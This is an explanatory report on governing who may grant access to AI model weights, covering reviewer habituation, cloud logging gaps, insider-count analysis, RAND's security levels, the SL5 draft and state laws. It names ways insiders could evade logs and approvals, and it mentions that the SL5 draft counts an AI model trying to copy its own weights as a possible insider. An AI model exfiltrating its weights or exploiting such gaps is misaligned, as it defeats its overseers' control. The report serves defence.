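Companies competing to train models may object that approvals slow research. Code review gives some idea of the wait. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers took a median of 3.9 hours to respond to code written by AI agents in the first half of their reviews, and 13.5 hours in the second half. An engineer who urgently needs to fix a failing model can't wait that long.

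Most researchers never need to read the weights, so few would have to wait for the custodian's approval. The laboratory can approve on-call engineers before their shifts begin and keep an emergency access route that alerts the custodian at once. Delays would be a bigger problem if every change to storage or computing needed the custodian's approval. Keeping the weights in a separate account avoids this, because ordinary work doesn't touch that account.

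Approvers may also come to approve out of habit. Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews of changes proposed by AI coding agents, written by 400 people who had each done at least ten. The share approved rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half, and from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, 1.01 per review in the first tenth and 0.79 in the last.

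The reviewers may have grown more approving because they learned that the agents' code was good, or because the code improved. Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality over time. They favour habit as the explanation because the reviewers who grew more approving also cut back most on comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient in general. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found a related change at one company, where the share of code changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at around 50%.

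Both studies are about code, and a request to read the weights is simpler than a long program. But they are directly relevant to pipelines, where a reviewer who approves a code change may also be approving a grant of access.

Short-lived access makes the problem worse because it requires more approvals. If six engineers each need approval every working day, the custodian handles about 120 requests a month, almost all of them proper. If approval lasts 30 days, the custodian handles about six. A laboratory that wants careful decisions should therefore require fewer approvals, and it can still require each engineer to activate the access daily and leave a record. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals.

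Requiring a written reason may not help. An expert interviewed for *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) had tried this in access reviews, and one user typed question marks into every box.

### Whether reviewers notice wrong access

In an access review, somebody looks at existing access and decides who should keep it. Early research concentrated on making this task easier. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed practitioners, who described difficulties with the number of decisions, technical complexity, frequency, mistakes and unusual cases. They designed an interface that showed reviewers more about each user's job and past access, and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. A thesis on the same work, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems* (2014),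 gives the number as 430. The new interface made people more efficient in five of seven tasks, more accurate in one and less accurate in another.

Groll (2025) reprints a 2021 study, written with Sascha Kern, Ludwig Fuchs and Günther Pernul, of one quarterly review of permissions at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The company asked 855 reviewers to make 71,464 decisions about individual permissions. They kept 67,116, removed 887 (1.2%) and left 3,461 undecided.

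That low figure could mean nearly all the access was right. To look for mistakes, Groll and his co-authors trained a model of each reviewer's decisions, then had the other reviewers' models vote on each permission that someone had kept, giving more weight to models trained on decisions about similar people and permissions. Out of 36,181 decisions about one large application, the method flagged 33 as suspicious, and experts from the companies involved agreed that 30 were wrong.

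In one case, a manager had marked two employees' permissions for removal because they had left the company. A system administrator who didn't know this had kept four others. Some reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly. The researchers set the method to flag only the clearest cases, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes the method missed.

Baumer and colleagues measured reviewers' mistakes directly by inventing a company whose correct permissions they knew. They gave 102 students, mostly of business informatics and IT security, a one-page description of a marketing department with three teams. Each student judged the same 160 permissions, of which 80 were wrong. The students took 22 minutes on average, and 21.6% of the permissions they kept were wrong. Going by the reported averages, a typical student kept about 19 of the 80 wrong permissions and removed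 about nine of the 80 right ones.

Reviewing permissions in a company is harder than the students' task. The students had a clear written policy and nobody to offend, and they knew each decision was theirs alone. In a company, a colleague who loses access complains at once, while nobody notices an unnecessary permission, and earlier reviewers share the blame for it. Wrong permissions are also rarer than one in two, so reviewers have less reason to look hard. The ten experts whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed guessed that about 23% of permissions in larger organisations are excessive. The European company's reviewers removed only 1.2%, but the 23% is an estimate and the company may have had fewer excessive permissions than most.

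The experiment also tested whether a default answer helps. A third of the students saw "keep" already selected for every permission, a third saw "remove", and the rest saw no default. Students removed 77.2 permissions on average when the default was "remove", compared with 67.5 without a default. They also finished faster, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly. One student in the "keep" group accepted everything, and one in the "remove" group rejected everything. The six students who took six minutes or less were noticeably less accurate than the rest, so very quick reviews are worth checking again.

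Removing access to weights by default is still sensible, because an engineer who loses access wrongly only has to ask again, while one who keeps it wrongly can copy a file that the laboratory can't recall. The laboratory can let access lapse after 30 days unless the custodian renews it, and the list of people with access should be short enough for the custodian to know everyone on it. In crowd labelling, where many paid workers or volunteers sort data, organisers test the labellers by inserting items whose answers they already know. The laboratory could similarly test its approvers and reviewers with an occasional request that they ought to refuse.

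Okta's *Access Certification Helping Reviewers Decide whether to Approve or Revoke Access* describes managers reviewing the access of the people who report to them. A manager may have requested that access, so a custodian would be a more independent reviewer. The custodian should also see the programs, jobs and administrators that can reach the weights, because a list of employees in WeightRead leaves them out.

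Some products now point reviewers to the decisions that matter most. Okta's *Security access reviews* describes labels such as "Crown Jewel" for critical resources and a ranking by likely harm. Oracle sells both periodic reviews and reviews triggered by an event. If Tomas changes teams, the custodian could review his access that day instead of at the end of the quarter.

### Alerts and logs

A review after three months is too late to stop someone copying the weights, since a two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The laboratory therefore needs an alert as soon as anybody changes the key's policy, the roles that can read the weights, the list of approvers or the logging settings. Somebody other than the administrators has to receive the alert and be able to cut off access within minutes. Even then, removing the permission may not take effect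 at once. Google Cloud's *Understanding allow policies* says that changes take time to spread through its systems.

In Sandhu and Bhamidipati's Oracle version of URA97, the database administrator owned both the rules and the log. Cloud platforms make it possible to separate the two. The laboratory can send its AWS logs to another account and lock them for a set period in a mode that prevents any user from changing or deleting them. The remaining way to destroy the logs early is to close that account, which the company's top administrators can do.

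A protected log is only useful if it records the right events. In Google Cloud, the policy that grants access can also exempt people from the log of who read which data. An administrator who can edit this policy could give Maya access and keep her reads out of the log. The policy change would still appear in a separate log that customers can't switch off, so the auditor should check that log for exemptions as well as grants.

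Audit logs may also omit refused attempts to change access. Google Cloud's *Use custom organization policies for allow policies* says that when an organisation-wide rule blocks a change to the access policy at the top level of the organisation, no audit log records the attempt. An administrator could then test the rule repeatedly without leaving a record in those logs.

### The holder of the top role

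Somebody can still remove any of these controls. Sandhu and colleagues placed one trusted officer above all the other administrators, and the cloud platforms do much the same. A developer can still narrow the top role. Microsoft's *Assign a user as an administrator of an Azure subscription with conditions* recommends a condition even for an Owner, which might, for example, let them assign only a role for managing virtual machines, and only to programs. But a Global Administrator who elevates their access can remove the condition.

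A developer can also keep the top account out of daily use and divide its sign-in between two people. One could hold the password and the other the required physical key. Any use of the account should alert the custodian and the auditor. These procedures must also cover account recovery. AWS can reset the password of an account's most powerful user through a registered email address, so whoever runs the company's mail may control part of the access to the top account.

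The split makes emergencies harder to handle, because two people have to be available when something breaks. A laboratory can name a deputy for each half, but every deputy creates more pairs of insiders who could collude.

### The laboratory rebuilt

The laboratory can now combine these controls. It moves the bucket, the key and the serving job into an AWS account of their own, where no researcher works. The key's policy names the people who may read the weights and refuses everyone else except the serving job. It also requires the label that shows a person is in Cleared. Write K for the people whom the policy names. Then

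u can read the weights if and only if u ∈ K and u ∈ Cleared.

AWS checks both parts whenever somebody uses the key. If the holder of SecurityOffice removes Tomas from Cleared, Tomas loses access when his current session ends, which may be some hours later. Making Research senior to WeightRead would no longer help Maya, because the policy checks the person as well as the role.

An organisation-wide denial stops everyone in the account except a dedicated pipeline from changing the key's policy, the account's other policies and roles, or the serving job. The pipeline applies a change only after the custodian and a platform engineer, who report to different people, both approve it. Changing the approvers or the pipeline's own conditions also requires both approvals, so a dishonest custodian can't appoint a friend without the engineer's approval. Each name lapses after 30 days, and the logs go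 to a locked account that an auditor reads.

Before the rebuild, a single cloud administrator could use any of the powers below to give access to someone who already had clearance. The table shows the minimum number of insiders needed to do the same after the rebuild, including approvers and the people who run the pipeline.

| Power | How an insider might use it | Fewest insiders | Who they are |
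|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Name a cleared colleague in the key's policy | 2 | The custodian and a platform engineer |
| Permissions | Open the bucket and key to another role | 2 | The same two |
| Hierarchy | Let researchers' jobs use the serving job's role | 2 | The same two |
| Rules | Change the approvers or the pipeline's conditions | 2 | The same two |
| Rules | Lift the organisation-wide denial | 1, or 2 with a split sign-in | Whoever can use the management account |
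| Acting as another user | Take over Tomas's account | 1 | An administrator who can reset his sign-in |
| Acting as the pipeline | Use its credentials without any approval | 1 | Whoever controls the machine it runs on |

Maya needs three insiders for the first row, because the holder of SecurityOffice must also put her in Cleared. The custodian and the engineer could bring the number back to two by removing the clearance requirement from the key's policy. To keep it at three, the laboratory has to put the requirement in the organisation-wide denial, where neither of them can edit it.

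The numbers are also correct only if approvers check what they approve. If the platform engineer approves every plausible request, a dishonest custodian can add a colleague without an accomplice. If both approve every plausible request, Maya may need only a convincing story and a clearance. An engineer could also hide an instruction to copy the weights inside an ordinary update to the serving job. That update needs two approvals, but neither approver has to be dishonest.

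The laboratory can limit who is able to take over Tomas's account, but it can't rule out a takeover. Microsoft lets a company mark a directory group so that ordinary help-desk staff can't reset its members' passwords or second sign-in checks. If the laboratory puts everybody who can read the weights in such a group, a Privileged Authentication Administrator or Global Administrator can still reset them alone. A takeover would require two people if the weight account also needed a separate physical key, which the custodian's staff issue and the directory can't replace, but the laboratory would then have another set of credentials to manage.

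The machine that runs the pipeline is harder to protect, because its operator can use any credentials it holds. The laboratory could split the machine's operation between two people, or let the pipeline hold credentials only for the few minutes after an approval. Under the second measure, the operator would have to wait until a genuine change is approved, but could still alter that change.

Tomas doesn't need any administrator's help. He can already read the weights, so he can give Maya a copy without changing anybody's access.

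## What do AI developers, security frameworks and laws require of those who grant access to weights?

The most detailed security guidance for AI developers limits how many people may read or copy a model's weights, but it has no rule specifically for the administrators who can grant that access. Some of its general rules also apply to administrators, and a 2026 draft standard requires a vetted weight custodian to take part in approvals. Developers follow this guidance voluntarily. US state laws are binding, but they leave each developer to write its own security framework.

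These documents differ in how strictly they limit who may read the weights and who may grant that access, and in whether they require anyone to check.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at companies that build the most capable models. For each level, they listed the minimum measures a system would need, including all those from the levels below. RAND offers these benchmarks as information for security teams, not as a standard that anyone must meet.

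| Level | Attackers it should keep out | Who may have access to the weights | Who approves or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees | The security team reviews the system at least once a year |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Relevant employees, which can mean the whole development team | An accredited outside organisation tests the system |
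| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to 100 people with limited output, 50 on an isolated network and 20 who may make copies | Two people approve changes to sensitive code, and several approve each full copy |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | As SL3, with screening modelled on that for US nuclear weapons staff | Changes to the code that gives access wait at least 24 hours |
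| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | As SL4, and nobody may work with the system alone | Several people approve any data that leaves an isolated network |

RAND's security levels don't cover insider threats until SL3, though RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks at SL2. If the example laboratory met only SL2, Priya could add a friend to WeightRead. The log would record the change, but the benchmark doesn't require anyone else to approve it.

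### Where administrators fit

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. The four entries in the category "Undermining the Access Control System Itself" are weaknesses in encryption or sign-in, deliberate backdoors, bugs in the code, and access to secret material that undermines a protocol. In each, the attacker defeats the access system. None covers administrators who misuse their power to grant access, because the system works as its designers intended when an administrator adds Maya to WeightRead.

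Entries such as incorrect configuration, bribery and "organizationally approved access", all in other categories, fit that administrator better. A laboratory could therefore fix every flaw in its access system and still do nothing about the power to grant access. The experts disagreed widely about how easily attackers could recruit or plant people, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

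SL2's rule on *sensitive interactions* comes closest to covering administrators. These interactions include direct access to the weights, work on code that can access them, and changes to any code or configuration files that affect the system's security. Only relevant employees may carry them out, they must use a physical security key, and the system must keep a record that nobody can edit.

The rule clearly covers an administrator who edits the encryption key's policy, because that changes the configuration that protects the weights. It's less clear that it covers adding Maya to a group in the company directory, because a member list isn't obviously a configuration file and a different team may run the directory. This matters more at SL3, where security staff must review every sensitive action before it takes effect. If the laboratory doesn't count group changes as sensitive, nobody has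 to review them.

SL3's two-person rule is narrower still, since it applies to updates to sensitive code. Administrators at the rebuilt laboratory change access through a pipeline, so every grant is a change to code and needs two people. The rule might not apply to any grant at a laboratory where administrators add people to groups on a settings page. RAND does insist that nobody should be able to bypass the approval, for example by opening the files directly instead of using the standard tools.

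Two more general measures also affect administrators. At SL1, each user has the lowest privilege they need, based on a few predefined roles such as engineering, human resources and IT. Roles this broad could give everyone in IT the same powers. At SL2, the security team records which people, devices, services, roles and processes can access which resources, and frequently removes unneeded permissions. That record would show that the serving job can read the weights, but it would show who can grant access only if the team also recorded who can change groups and policies.

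### Taking away direct access

From SL3 upwards, RAND would stop even authorised users from reading the weight file directly, since anyone who can read it can copy it. It describes three ways for them to work with a model instead:

- They use functions that the security team has judged difficult to abuse. For example, a function might accept text and return only the model's answer.
- They run any code they like on a server that sends out very little data.
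- They work freely in a room whose computers have no outside connections, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

RAND suggests that a server of the second kind might release less than 1% of the weights' size in a year. In one of its examples, the server sends out 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying out the laboratory's two-terabyte file would take about 570 years. In another, each approved researcher gets a gigabyte a month, with a fixed limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would take out 12 gigabytes in a year, well under 1% of the file, but 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes, or 30%. RAND warns that even a quarter of some models' weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. The limit on accounts therefore matters as much as the limit on each researcher, and whoever can raise either one has a form of grant power.

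These measures make a wrong grant less damaging. If Priya adds Maya to the group that uses the restricted server, Maya can get data only slowly and doesn't get the weights file. The most important powers are then changing the server's code and copying the full weights. RAND limits the ability to make copies to 20 people and requires several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each copy.

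The three conditions burden researchers. RAND notes that much existing work, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings, needs full access to the weights and meets none of the conditions. Experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

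SL3 adds an insider threat programme. The developer runs background checks on all employees, and screens those with access to the weights or to "any sensitive systems" every six months. An identity administrator without access to the weights should fall into the second group if the laboratory counts its directory as a sensitive system. Employees also learn how to report suspicious behaviour. According to a US Department of Defense study that RAND cites, people noticed something concerning before the arrest in almost 40% of convictions of employees for taking data.

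An outside team must also test the system with an employee's credentials, and it may ask for any other access that would let it test another part. At the laboratory, the team could ask for Priya's account and check whether she can give a stranger access to the weights. This is the closest the benchmark comes to an independent test of the power to grant access, but it happens only if the team thinks to ask for such an account.

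### Delay, hardware and lost keys

Two approvals don't help if one attacker controls both approvers' accounts. SL4 therefore requires a delay, for example 24 hours, before changes to the code that gives access to the weights take effect, so that other people can see and block them. RAND describes an attacker who takes over several employees' devices and uses them overnight to propose and approve a change. If somebody took over the accounts of the laboratory's custodian and platform engineer on a Saturday night, a 24-hour delay would give the auditor until Sunday night to notice. RAND applies the delay only to the code that gives access to the weights, so the laboratory would have to extend it to its key policy.

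SL4 also moves some of the protection into hardware. With *confidential computing*, a processor keeps the key to the weights inside a protected area, where only approved, signed code can use it. An administrator can't release the key by editing a cloud policy, because the key never leaves the processor. Whoever can approve and sign that code has the power to grant access instead. In 2024 the experts overwhelmingly supported this approach but considered the versions for AI chips immature.

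Other SL4 measures concern senior leaders. Employees need clear instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access, including how to report it outside the company, such as to the FBI, if a senior official is involved. The security team can also veto product or network decisions that would weaken security.

SL5 prohibits recovery systems for any key that protects the weights. Administrators therefore can't use one to grant access, but if the developer loses a key, it loses whatever that key encrypts. AWS's default key policy, by contrast, preserves a recovery route that the account's administrators can also use to grant access. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

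### Work on the highest level since 2024

RAND's 2026 study of research techniques keeps the 2024 security levels for weights and adds a parallel set for techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. They add that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so whoever grants access to a model's weights may also be giving away some of those techniques.

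The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its aims include insider security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of the task force's standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. The draft covers measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips, and leaves much else to existing standards. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, up to $1 billion and several years.

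The draft would keep the weights in *enclaves*, isolated areas within a network that has no outside connections. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. The draft also comes closer than RAND to regulating those who grant access, in three ways.

Under the draft, two people must authorise operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest of five sensitivity levels. At the laboratory, an identity administrator and a platform administrator could not approve such an operation together. Thiergart and colleagues let each developer list the actions that need two people, but ask for emphasis on those that involve the models or the encryption keys that protect them. A change to the key's policy seems to be such an action, but a change to a directory group may not need two people unless the developer lists it.

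The developer gives every job in the company a sensitivity level based on its access to the protected models and to "security-critical infrastructure", so an administrator who never reads weights can hold a sensitive job. The developer has to reconsider the level every year and whenever the job's duties or access change significantly. If the laboratory let PlatformAdmin assign Research and Cleared as well as WeightRead, it would have to reassess the job, but it wouldn't have to work out that Bob now needed one insider instead of three.

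Third, the developer vets its staff. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and the developer also interviews candidates for the two highest levels, along with their references. It screens people at the highest level again every 13 months, whereas RAND suggests every six months at SL3, but it also monitors them continuously between screenings.

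Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against such attackers, and give that as a reason for requiring two people. They leave open whether governments would have to help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level.

The draft also counts AI models among the possible insiders, since a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company. Many defences against spies would also work against such a model, according to Thiergart and colleagues, but the first draft contains no defences designed specifically for one. It doesn't set out how to treat an AI agent that can change access policies.

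### NIST's general controls

The draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many high-security organisations use. Four controls in the catalogue relate most directly to the power to grant access.

| Control | What it would mean for the laboratory's administrators |
|---|---|
| Account management (AC-2) | Rules for opening, changing and closing accounts, including their own |
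| Separation of duties (AC-5) | Different people hold PlatformAdmin, SecurityOffice and the auditor's job |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | The holder of PlatformAdmin can assign WeightRead and nothing else |
| Dual authorisation (AC-3(2)) | A second person must approve a grant, if the laboratory lists grants among the actions covered |

The condition in the last row gives organisations wide discretion. The NIST control, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, requires dual authorisation for "privileged commands and/or other actions" that the organisation chooses. One laboratory could list every change to the key's policy and another only the deletion of backups, and both would have applied the control. NIST also suggests rotating the people who authorise, to make collusion harder, and considering the risks of requiring a second approval when public safety needs an immediate response.

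The SL5 draft adds guidance on dual authorisation but relies on existing standards for the other three controls, so it gives developers no specific advice on how to divide an administrator's job.

NIST is writing its own additions for AI, called control overlays, which will cover components such as model weights. The project was originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and is now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation already has NIST's recommended controls for moderate-impact systems in place, and asks readers whether that assumption is right. If a developer lacks those controls, an overlay built on them would leave gaps in the developer's ordinary management of its administrators.

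### What developers have promised

By the time of RAND's study, several developers had published their own policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) and the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023). In both, the company commits to meeting safety requirements tied to a model's capabilities and risks. RAND observed that such policies depended on security but did not yet contain concrete plans for it, and offered its security levels as a rough blueprint.

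A commitment of this kind is weaker evidence than a description of what a company does, and both are weaker than an outsider's check. These studies rely on experts' impressions of practice. Many of the experts RAND consulted believed that organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Neither study tested whether a particular company's administrators could grant access alone.

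Developers' security staff have also helped to write the guidance. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer, among others, for contributing. This doesn't commit either company to the standard, and the draft states that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

### State laws

In July 2026 Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to pass a broad safety law for developers of the most capable models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act, SB 315, closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act.

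The Illinois act requires large developers to write, publish and carry out a framework for catastrophic risks, and to update it every year. The framework must address cybersecurity, internal governance and risks from the developer's own use of its models, among other things, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026). Access to weights falls most naturally under cybersecurity, and who may grant it could also come under internal governance.

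The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed by the Senate, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that can arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model". The harms it covers include death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Because the definition includes storage, a developer could have to consider what might happen if somebody copied a stored model, even one it had never released.

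Illinois's AI safety act requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and California and New York law have no equivalent (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028.

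An audit of this kind can check whether a developer keeps to its framework, so what the auditor can find depends on how the framework is worded. If it requires a custodian and a platform engineer to approve every grant, an auditor can compare the approvals with the log. If it only restricts access to authorised staff, Priya's friend becomes authorised when she adds him to WeightRead, and the auditor may find nothing wrong.

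The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that. The act may do more by making concealment harder. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that its duties on internal whistleblower reporting are stronger than those in the other two, which could help an employee who suspects a senior administrator.

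The table compares these frameworks and state laws. It does not cover the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has a chapter on security, or what individual developers now publish about access to their own weights.

| Document | Limits on who may read weights | Limits on who may grant access | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL1 and SL2 | Relevant employees only | Least privilege; a physical security key and a log for changes to security configuration | Internal reviews; outside testing from SL2 |
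| RAND, SL3 to SL5 | 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several for a full copy; no specific rule for assigning roles | Outside testers with employee credentials; regular screening |
| SL5 draft standard | Signed code only, inside isolated enclaves | Two people for operations on weights, one of them a custodian | Yearly review of each job's sensitivity; repeated vetting |
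| NIST dual authorisation | Only if the organisation lists reading as an action that needs two people | Only if the organisation lists grants | The second person who authorises |
| Illinois SB 315 | Set by the developer in its cybersecurity framework | Set by the developer in its framework | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Similar template to Illinois | Similar template to Illinois | No equivalent of the yearly audit |
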